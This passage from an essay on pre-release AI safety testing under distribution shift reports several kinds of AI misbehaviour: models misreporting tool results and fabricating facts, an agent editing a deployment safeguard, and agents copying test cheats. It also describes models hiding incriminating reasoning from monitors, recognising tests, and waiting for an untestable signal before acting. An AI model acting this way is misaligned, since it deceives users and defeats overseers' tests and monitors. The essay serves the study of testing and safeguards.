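| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting facts it believes to be false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
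| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's best result is in the first row, where the rate of misreported tool results tripled and the forecast was off by 4%. Its worst is in the last row, for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was that this would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, and the actual rate was 21 times the forecast.

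Over 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 for all the forecasts, and reusing the old rates for GPT-5.4 would also have given about 1.5.

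Williams and colleagues had planned a formal comparison with this "nothing changes" forecast. If a grader flags K of N replies and the forecast rate was p, the forecast's score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score means the forecast gave the actual count a higher probability. Simulation had the lower score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The average depends heavily on a few behaviours. Simulation improved the score most for misreported tool results and worsened it most for false facts and calculator hacking.

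Simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of about 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the other 9. This comparison favours simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on behaviours selected for having changed. Still, simulation gave developers a correct warning about tool results, which a forecast of no change could never have done.

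The evidence that simulation predicts rates better than the older test is also thin. To convert the older test's scores into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each kind of content using only three earlier models. Simulation came closer for six of the nine kinds, but with the forecasts registered before release, the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.13). With the April forecasts, the difference was clear at first (p = 0.006) but became marginal (p = 0.047) after the researchers corrected a mistake that had weakened the older test. By then they had already seen the outcomes, and they say the final result shouldn't count as confirmation.

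Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have found it before the model's release. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers knew of in these ChatGPT conversations, so the search could be tested on only this case, and we can't tell how many subtler behaviours it would miss.

### Changed conversations and an unfaithful test environment

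A forecast can go wrong because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two after release by running GPT-5.4 on its own conversations as well. For each behaviour,

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The model is the same in both brackets. In the first, the simulated environment is also the same and only the source of the conversations differs, while the second compares simulation with real use for the same source of conversations.

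The two errors can cancel. If changed conversations double a forecast and the environment cuts it to a third, the forecast is still two-thirds of the true value. An accurate forecast can therefore contain two large errors, and one of them may be gone at the next release.

Most of the error in the worst forecasts came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changed conversations can therefore explain a factor of at most 2.5 in the calculator-hacking forecast, and the environment explains the remaining factor of at least 8.

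The researchers suspect that the main cause was their use of different software from ChatGPT's to generate the simulated replies, which they have since fixed. A difference in the environment could plausibly cause a larger forecasting error than a change in conversations. For changed conversations alone to make a behaviour 20 times as common, the requests that provoke it would have to become far more common within a few months. But calculator hacking needs a browser, so it can almost vanish from the simulation if the browser works differently there.

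This is good news for the method, since engineers can fix an environment more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But the result comes from successive versions of one product, a few months apart. Usage drifts, as the Claude Code sessions showed, and a major new feature could change it much faster. Even while a single model was in use, the rates of most behaviours varied more from week to week than they typically did between models. Changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of that variation. Any variation they don't explain is a reason to replay only the most recent conversations, which the researchers had not done.

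A developer can also remove some of the environment's error by comparing two simulations. If the environment multiplies both models' rates by the same factor, that factor cancels out of the ratio between them. In simulation, the rate of harassment was 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Both simulated rates were much too low, but comparing them correctly showed little change.

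OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model family released in July, uses this comparison. It forecast that the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would produce about as much forbidden content as GPT-5.5, with forbidden sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. The environment had improved, and when GPT-5.5 answered its own conversations in simulation, the median error was 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

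The final step was to check old forecasts against outcomes, but OpenAI had changed the simulation too much since forecasting GPT-5.5's behaviour to make a fair comparison. It says it will prioritise such checks. Every improvement to the method makes past forecasts weaker evidence about new ones, so a developer that wants a track record has to run the old method alongside the new one for at least one release.

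### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of tests for misalignment. Replayed conversations should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, since real people wrote the messages.

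Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. First, they gave a separate copy of the model whole conversations and asked whether each was real or a test. It judged 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones to be tests. For the traditional evaluations, the figure was 98.9% to 100%. Many of these were easy to spot because they contained exam-style questions or asked for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

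This first measure shows whether a model can recognise a test when asked, and the other two show how often it reasons about being tested while it works. One monitor searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that it was in an alignment test. The monitor found them in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from the two groups of alignment tests. Another monitor searched for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model. It found metagaming in 0.12% of real conversations, and in 62% and 76% of samples from the two groups. On all three measures, the rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real ones.

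These are averages, and the behaviours that matter are rare. About 5 in 100,000 of GPT-5.4's replies contained extremist content. A model could recognise every replayed conversation of that kind as a test, and the average would barely change. Measuring evaluation awareness in the conversations where misbehaviour is most likely would be more informative.

The test also left out one possible clue, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, another model wrote the earlier replies, and a capable new model might notice that they don't sound like its own.

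### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

Replay is much harder for agents, because an agent's next step depends on what its tools return. A single task in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and websites. Developers can rarely recreate all of these as they were during the original task. They also can't run an untested model on the live systems, because it might cause the damage they are trying to forecast.

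Williams and colleagues had another language model make up the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI's own employees, with GPT-5.5 continuing work that GPT-5.4 had begun. To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulating model four aids:

- The original session, so that it can return the same result when the agent makes the same call, including any error that occurred the first time.
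- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can run commands.
- A database of past tool calls and the responses to them.
- Read-only access to network services.

A judge, also a language model, saw a real and a simulated ending to the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In later tests with newer models, the figure was about 42%, so a better judge may still find differences.

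OpenAI has since used the method to compare models before release. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation showed more serious misbehaviour than for GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real use inside OpenAI showed an increase of similar size. The monitoring is a useful check, but it covers only OpenAI's employees, who work differently from its customers.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger comparison, on 54,218 Codex tasks. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 times for GPT-6 Astra. "Serious" here means behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. If the flags are independent, a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The simulation also gave examples of the misbehaviour to expect. In one, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to deploy an emergency change, and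 it edited a safeguard that allowed deployment only from the main copy of the code.

Evaluation awareness was higher than in the ChatGPT study. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models had produced the original sessions, so part of the gap may come from differences between models rather than from the simulation. For this reason, OpenAI gives more weight to the judge's 42.6%. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags on tasks where neither model showed signs of awareness. Awareness visible in the reasoning therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unstated awareness still could.

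Outside testers have raised the same problem about their own tests of this model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which also used language models to simulate tools, found that GPT-6 Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in them. AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected the model's behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, said that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way, given how often the model recognised that it was being tested, as quoted by Transformer, a news site about AI. Neither group was assessing deployment simulation, but that method's results for agents also depend on the assumption that a model behaves in a simulation as it would in use.

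### Public conversations as a substitute

Only the developer has its users' recent conversations. To see whether outsiders could make similar forecasts, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Seegmiller and Preum used. The models in those conversations were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. With WildChat, 63.9% of the researchers' predictions about which of two models would misbehave more were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. So an outsider using WildChat could tell roughly how common different failures are, but would often be wrong about which of two models is safer.

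Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When the graders for misaligned behaviour worked without it, the average error on WildChat rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference small enough to be chance. It is encouraging that two-year-old conversations were useful at all, but they may be a poorer guide to another company's models or to coding agents.

### Conversations and failures that replay misses

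The ChatGPT forecasts cover only part of the product's use. Williams and colleagues left out users who don't let OpenAI train on their data, temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and use of the models through other companies' software. People may well ask for different things in a temporary chat, which leaves no history. A low forecast rate is evidence about these excluded uses only if there is some reason to think they resemble the ones that were included.

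The forecasts also depend on what the graders can detect. Graders read the chain of thought to identify misaligned behaviour, and some definitions require evidence from it. For example, a reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew better. If a new model left out such evidence, its measured fabrication rate would fall to zero even if it fabricated as much as its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Some of the fall from 73 serious flags to 34 may therefore have occurred because the monitor had less evidence.

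Rare failures are out of reach, and OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages.

Replay is weakest when a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't. People ask for what they think a model can manage, so old conversations contain few requests that would bring out a new ability. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not caught. A simulation seeded with shorter tasks would probably have missed these failures too.

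### Simulated customers at Nubank

Another approach is to simulate the users as well. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, tests the agents that help customers with their cards. A language model plays a customer with a goal and a style of speaking, and another system simulates the responses of the bank's tools. Because the customer reacts to what the agent says, a test can follow a conversation that goes wrong over several turns, unlike a test that replays a single reply. The bank can also invent situations that don't appear in its records. The drawback is that no real person wrote the customer's messages.

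Real customers used 50 words or fewer in 89.0% of conversations, while simulated customers did so in only 22.4%. When bank staff read 100 conversations, half of them simulated, they correctly identified 77 as real or simulated.

A simulation can be unrealistic in these ways and still rank two agents correctly. Alcobaça and colleagues tested this on four versions of an agent that the bank had already used, comparing failure scores in 250 simulated and 1,000 real conversations for each. The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the two in between. The correlation was 0.74, which is weak evidence with only four versions, because unrelated, normally distributed scores would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. The design of the simulation clearly mattered, since a simpler one, in which a language model played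 the customer without a detailed plan, ranked the best version last.

The bank uses these simulations to decide which agents to try on real customers. It ran 29 configurations built on openly available models through more than 16,000 simulated conversations and picked one for further work. That configuration failed to retrieve the right information in 35.2% of simulated conversations, compared with 2.4% for the agent then in use. The team revised the configuration's instructions to reduce these failures, then tested it against the existing agent in a live trial. The share of customers who solved their problem without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

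The live trial confirms that this agent was a good choice. It can't show how many of the rejected configurations would have done as well, because no customer used them. Rejecting a good agent does the bank little harm. Passing a bad one would be worse, but the live trial is a second safeguard because the bank can stop it after a few thousand conversations. The simulation also doesn't use the bank's real systems, so if the agent orders a replacement card and the real system sends two, the bank can find out only from the live trial.

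## Where expected shifts are too weak a standard

A model can pass every test on the shifts its developer expects and still be unsafe to release. Attackers may look for its weak points, a failure may be too rare to appear in any test, or the release itself may change how people and other AI systems behave. The model may behave well only while little is at stake, or the world may change in a way nobody forecast. The developer can address some of these cases by testing a wider set of shifts, but in others nobody could have listed the right shifts in advance or tested them safely.

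### Attackers choose the inputs

Ordinary users send dangerous inputs only by chance, but an attacker looks for one that works and sends it repeatedly. A low failure rate in past use is therefore weak evidence of safety against attack. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) cites an artificial dataset on which a classifier misclassified fewer than one in 100 million ordinary cases, yet an adversary could reliably find errors.

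The best reply is to put the attacker's feasible actions into the shift set. Let A(x) be the set of inputs that an attacker can produce starting from x, without changing the correct answer y. The worst-case risk is then

R_A(f) = E_P[ max { ℓ(f(x′), y) : x′ in A(x) } ]

The definition of worst-case risk stays the same, and past frequency no longer matters. But someone has to choose A, and Gilmer and colleagues thought most researchers had chosen it badly. Well over fifty papers on defending classifiers assumed that an attacker receives a random example and can change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers had to make changes too small for a person to notice, and found none. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture or film it off a television because their viewers don't mind, and spammers write their messages from scratch.

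Gilmer and colleagues also tested what happens when changes to an image exceed the limit a defence assumes. Nobody had broken the best defence for a classifier of handwritten digits when each pixel's brightness could change by at most 0.3. When the researchers changed only the background, by as much as they liked, and left the digit legible, the defended classifier failed on every image. Another attack, which drew a line across the digit at a random angle, typically needed six tries to fool the classifier.

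Some attackers face no restriction on the input. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything. The set A of inputs available to the attacker then includes any input the classifier gets wrong, so the worst-case risk is 1 for every imperfect model. Useful limits on such an attacker come from outside the model, such as a cap on the number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63%. If a service bans an account after its first failed attempt, the attacker has only a 1% chance of getting into each account.

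The standard also depends on whether the attackers or the developer move first. If attackers settle on a method before the developer trains the model, their inputs form a distribution that the developer can sample and train on. If the developer moves first, the model has to withstand every method in A. Spam filtering alternates between the two. Gilmer and colleagues praise a filter built to catch deliberate misspellings because spammers were using them at the time, even though the filter would still make errors in the worst case. A company that runs a language model on its own servers can respond to new attacks in the same way, but if it has published the model, it can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

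How much ordinary accuracy to give up for a defence depends on how often attackers are present. Suppose a defence prevents D errors per hundred attacked inputs and adds d errors per hundred ordinary ones. If attackers send a share q of all inputs, the defence reduces the total number of errors when

qD > (1 − q)d

In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, the defended classifier is the better choice only if attackers send at least 7.1% of the inputs, because the defense gains about 13 times as much accuracy on attacked inputs as it loses on the rest. This calculation suits a spam filter, where most errors do about equal harm, but not a model that might explain how to make a nerve agent, where one successful attack could be enough to cause serious harm.

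Someone attacking a language model can type anything, and the main restriction is that the answer has to be useful to them. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. *The AI Safety Illusion* examines whether AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests, resemble the well-crafted requests of people with a hidden purpose. Even a realistic search that finds nothing is limited evidence of robustness. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later proved weaker than their inventors had reported.

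### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, and its developer has test conversations from exactly the right distribution. The chance of seeing at least one failure in a million of them is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

The developer will probably see none. With 100 million conversations a day, the same model fails ten times a day on average.

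A test with no failures does put a limit on the failure rate. If the rate is p, the chance of no failures in N independent conversations is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/N, or 3 per million here. At 100 million conversations a day, that still allows 300 failures a day. To lower the bound to one in 10 million, the developer would need 30 million conversations without a failure and a grader that would have recognised one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if more than a billion people run agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times.

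This problem exists even if P and Q are identical, so enlarging the shift set doesn't help. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the failure rate without waiting for failures. It uses the "elicitation probability" of each request, the chance that the model's answer shows the bad behaviour. For example, a model might refuse a request 9,999 times and comply once. A single answer would almost certainly look safe, but the probability of a harmful one can still be measured.

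They then look at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of requests. Let Q(n) be the level that one request in n reaches. (This Q is a threshold, not the deployment distribution.) Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that

−log Q(n) ≈ C n^(−k)

for constants C and k, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor. As an invented example, suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. Two further steps give exponents of about 2.67 and 1.78. Among 100,000 requests, the developer should therefore expect one to which the model gives a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time, though the test set contained nothing nearly as dangerous.

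Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all their settings, their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a large error, but a developer with a rough estimate of the risk can act before release.

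Another approach is importance sampling, which draws answers from a distribution in which failures are more common and gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. If 1% of those answers are failures, and the real model is 100,000 times less likely to produce each failure, the estimated failure rate is 0.01 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 10 million. A few thousand answers can then produce an estimate that would otherwise need tens of millions. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* applies this to the randomness in how a language model chooses its words, which can cause a failure even when the input is ordinary.

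These methods help with scale but not with distribution shift. Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and deployment requests come from the same distribution, and that people seeking harmful information don't adapt to the model's refusals. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports reliable forecasts for unseen requests, but its "deployment" set was a random 70% of 7,725 paraphrases of 309 harmful requests. The random split kept the two sets similar, and paraphrases of the same request could appear in both. If real users make different kinds of requests, the forecast estimates tail risk for the wrong distribution.

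### Low stakes and high stakes

Ten failures a day may be trivial or intolerable, depending on the consequences of each. In *Low-stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. In such a situation, only the system's average performance over a long period matters, and that period has to be much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

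In a low-stakes setting, developers don't need to foresee a shift. When the inputs change, the model does badly for a while, the developers retrain it on the new cases, and it recovers. No single mistake costs much, so the total cost of adapting stays small. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions made before the model can learn from new data, and T the total number of decisions. Christiano sets the goal of keeping the total loss, compared with a model that always acts as intended, to the order of

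ρk√T

For example, suppose a photo-sorting service can lose at most one cent per decision and makes 1,000 decisions before each update. If the constant in the bound is 1, the total loss over 100 million decisions is at most $100,000, or a tenth of a cent per decision. Over 10 billion decisions, the maximum total loss rises to $1 million, but the maximum average loss falls to a hundredth of a cent.

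The argument has gaps. The proof of such a bound covers only convex losses, where the error surface has a single valley, and neural network losses aren't convex. Christiano expects a similar result for neural networks on informal grounds. Retraining also requires a way to tell good decisions from bad ones, and the model must not be able to corrupt its own training or seize control before anyone corrects it.

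In a high-stakes setting, ρ is so large that a single decision can cause an unacceptable loss, so the bound is useless. Christiano treats "handling catastrophes" as the other half of the alignment problem and says he doesn't quite know how to formulate it.

The same model can be used where mistakes are easy to undo and where they aren't. If a coding agent deletes every file in a disposable copy of a project, its user loses ten minutes. The same agent with access to the only copy of a hospital's records can do permanent damage the first time it gets an unfamiliar instruction. Average test performance is good evidence for the first use, but for the second the developer also needs evidence about the worst single action the agent might take.

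### Deployment changes the distribution

The lender's model changed its own inputs by leading all the applicants to switch to Oxford shoes. AI agents can change their own inputs much faster, because they read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to see whether cheating spreads among them.

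Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected the wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code for particular test inputs and told them to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An honest agent submitted correct code that failed the test or reported the problem, while a cheating agent made its code return the expected wrong answer.

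When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which was marked "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of the jump from 7% has another cause. The team instructions included a sentence explaining that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. In a separate experiment, that sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. Agents in the live teams also weren't assigned at random to see a cheat, and some problems may simply have been easier to cheat on. The cleanest comparison comes from an experiment in which Vaid planted zero, one or three accepted cheats in the record:

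| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Seeing a single cheat changed most agents' behaviour, although their weights and the rule against cheating stayed the same. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats more often than an OpenAI one, so the ranking may depend on the task.

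Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings helped more when they came early. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when there was no warning. That number fell to 12 with one warning from an honest teammate and to 2 with two warnings. Once a cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

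A rough calculation shows why testing one agent at a time can mislead. Suppose a team of four agents works in rounds, and their cheats are always accepted. In the first round, 7% of agents cheat. After that, an agent cheats with probability 94% if it saw a cheat in the previous round and 4% if it didn't. The chance that at least one of an agent's three teammates cheated in the first round is 1 − 0.93³, or about 20%. If we treat the agents as independent, the cheating rate rises to 22% in the second round, 51% in the third and 83% in the fourth. The single-agent test accurately measured how agents behave before they see what their teammates did, but those conditions lasted only for the first round.

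The spread of cheating had limits. In networks of 256 agents that saw unlabelled code from six neighbours, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but on a second problem every agent followed the rule. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem within the same conversation (70% compared with 32%), but the difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

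Evidence from less controlled settings is mixed. For *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, the software engineer Daine Mawer (2026) ran Claude Code 200 times on a small project, including 80 runs with an old, approved cheat already in the code. No agent copied the cheat, but none removed it either. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. Their platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good technique found fraudulent proofs instead. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents that found bad examples in one incident may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

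The reply to the objection is again to enlarge the shift set. Vaid recommends letting agents see other agents' graded work during evaluation, and developers can plant examples of accepted cheating in that work. They should also test a new agent alongside copies of itself, because recordings of its predecessor's teams show only what the predecessor did.

Feedback from people changing their behavior in response to a model is harder to test. A lender could try its model on 1% of applicants first, but applicants have little reason to buy new shoes to improve their chances with a model that handles one application in a hundred. They start doing so once the whole market uses the model, so a small release can miss effects that depend on wide use.

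### Behaviour when the stakes become real

The objections so far apply even if the model treats tests and real use alike, but a capable model might not. If it had aims its developers would reject, it could behave well when misbehaving would achieve nothing, and act on those aims when it had a real chance of success.

Some people doubt that a stronger standard is needed, because models generalise well. They cite the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found between ordinary and shifted accuracy, and expect good behaviour to carry over too. One reply compares this evidence to the record of a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money. Bernie Madoff's fund paid its clients for more than a decade, in good markets and bad, and ordinary statistical practice would have predicted more returns. It collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis, when too many clients wanted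 their money back at once, a condition its record had not included. A later fraudster can also study Madoff's case and avoid the warning signs that investors learned from it. On this view, a developer needs to understand how the model works inside, just as an investor needs to find out how the fund makes money.

We can test the argument by asking how much a clean record should change our minds. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would misbehave in a dangerous setting, and that such a model gives itself away in any one test with probability s. A safe model always passes. After n independent clean tests, the odds that the model is dangerous are

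(1/9) × (1 − s)ⁿ

If s is 1%, then 500 clean tests reduce the probability from 10% to under 0.1%. If s is zero, it stays at 10% after any number of tests. The tests also have to be independent. If Madoff's fund could fail only in a mass withdrawal, ten good years without one repeated the same test ten times.

The Madoff analogy shows that a long record can be nearly worthless, but not that a model's record is. A Ponzi scheme has to collapse eventually because it owes more than it has, while nothing comparable forces a well-behaved model to start misbehaving. Developers can also do things Madoff's clients couldn't, such as running the same model on millions of inputs, changing one detail at a time and examining its internal activity. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects such experiments to become a powerful science of AI behaviour, and notes that people could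 never study one another so thoroughly.

But there is a specific reason to fear that s could be close to zero. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that a test of an untrusted model has to be safe, so its designers must limit the harm the model can do, while a useful deployment has to give the model some power to affect the world. That difference remains however realistic the test looks, and a sufficiently capable model might detect it. The model wouldn't need to classify every situation correctly, because it could behave well by default and wait for an opportunity that no tester could have staged. Carlsmith gives the example of the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number used as a cryptography challenge, which developers can't supply today. A model that received those factors could treat them as proof that it was not in a test written before anyone had found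 them.

Measuring whether a model can tell tests from deployment runs into the same problem, because it requires examples of the model's behaviour in a real deployment. One could build a "fake evaluation" and a "fake deployment" and see whether the model treats them differently, but both have to be safe, so a capable model could correctly recognise both as tests. For models of roughly human ability, the post proposes a partial solution in which skilled people try to tell tests from deployments, and their success is used to estimate a limit on how well the model could plausibly do. The post acknowledges that this leaves other strategies open. A commenter adds that training might produce a shallow habit that has the same effect as a sophisticated strategy, without any reasoning for a monitor to find.

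Carlsmith calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers have to infer how a model will behave on dangerous inputs from how it behaves on safe ones, and a serious enough error leaves no chance to try again. But the model only has to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every one that anyone can imagine. People also make successful predictions of this kind. Engineers landed people on the moon at the first attempt, and Carlsmith is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, though Bob has never had one.

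Neither example transfers directly to AI models. We can trust Bob because we know a great deal about people, including many who have had the chance to kill a friend. The moon landing relied on well-understood physics, and the moon could not mislead engineers about how hard it was to land on. Carlsmith agrees that possible deception and the opacity of current models make the problem much harder. If developers could rule out deception by other means, safe tests would regain much of their value, because developers could study how behaviour changes as models receive more power and extrapolate from a genuine trend.

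The shift set can include this case. "Situations in which the model could cause a catastrophe" is a clear description, but nobody can safely collect a test sample that matches it. The objection is therefore compatible with the second premise, that people can describe the shifts they expect, but not with the third, that developers can test models on those shifts.

### Abilities and events that nobody forecast

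A hospital that listed its expected shifts in 2019 might have included a severe flu season, and few people would have criticised it for leaving out the COVID-19 pandemic. Every forecast of how a model will be used can miss shifts in this way. This includes forecasts based on recent conversations, because people rarely ask a model for something they believe it can't do, so those conversations leave out requests they may make later.

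Carlsmith lists other inputs that developers can't yet supply, such as a world in which someone has cured cancer or invented advanced nanotechnology, or a much more intelligent version of the model itself. Some tests are possible but too slow or expensive to repeat, such as tests on tasks that take many months. As models become more capable, fewer tests are safe. A model that is good enough at hacking, for example, may be dangerous to run behind ordinary computer security, even for an evaluation.

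Developers can anticipate some of this. They can test whether a new model can do something before users ask for it. They can also plan for broad kinds of change, such as a new tool or a sudden rise in demand, without knowing the details. Past surprises are only weak evidence of how often new ones will come. In the ChatGPT study, one of three releases brought a significant new kind of misbehaviour that the researchers knew of. If releases were independent and equally likely to bring such a surprise, a 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 1% to about 91%. Even with a precise rate, developers would not know how bad the next surprise will be.

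This objection rests on the claim that nobody can know the full set of shifts a model will meet, so enlarging the set can't completely answer it. It shows that a good result on the expected shifts isn't enough on its own to justify releasing a model that could do irreversible harm. It doesn't justify demanding robustness to every shift, which no model can provide, and it applies equally to any other standard that relies on tests before release.

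### Stress tests and structural safeguards

When developers can describe a shift but don't know how likely it is, they can run stress tests, which put a model under deliberately harsh conditions. To test a model against attackers, skilled people search for failures using only actions a real attacker could plausibly take. To test a team of agents, developers plant bad examples that might never appear in ordinary work. Because the conditions are harsher than normal, these tests don't measure the failure rate in normal use, but they can show how the model behaves when those conditions arise.

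A structural safeguard limits the damage whatever the input. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of researchers who worry that attackers will fool self-driving cars by putting carefully designed stickers on stop signs. An attacker could more easily knock the sign over, and wind sometimes blows signs down, so any safe car has to cope with a junction where the stop sign is missing. A car that slows down and checks for traffic there will also cope with the stickers, whether or not its designers thought of them.

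In Christiano's terms, safeguards can turn a high-stakes setting into a lower-stakes one. Limiting an agent to actions someone can undo reduces ρ, the harm from the worst single decision. Checking its work sooner and correcting it faster reduces k. One such safeguard, which Vaid suggests for teams of agents, is to mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

Safeguards are especially valuable for failures too rare to measure. If a model attempts a catastrophic action ten times a day and a separate check blocks 99% of the attempts, one gets through every ten days. A second check of the same quality, if it fails independently, reduces this to about one every 1,000 days. But independence is a strong assumption. An attacker who gets past one check will look for a way past the next, and a deceptive model may do the same, or persuade a human reviewer that the action is harmless.

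Developers have to test the safeguards too, and those tests also rest on expectations about what could go wrong. But safeguards are usually easier to test than a language model, whose users might ask for more things than anyone could list. For example, an engineer can list the files an agent has permission to change and check that it can't change any others.

Tighter limits also make an agent less useful, so developers will be tempted to relax them as the agent builds a good record, even though it built that record under the limits. Limits on single actions can also miss harm that accumulates. Christiano describes a world where safeguards make any large change slow, so no AI system can take over in one sudden step. Things could still go badly wrong there through thousands of small changes that people approve without understanding.

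## Keeping a conditional safety claim true after release

A conditional safety claim is a claim that a system is safe provided its use stays within stated conditions. In the notation used so far, it has the form

if Q is in S, then R_Q(f) ≤ τ

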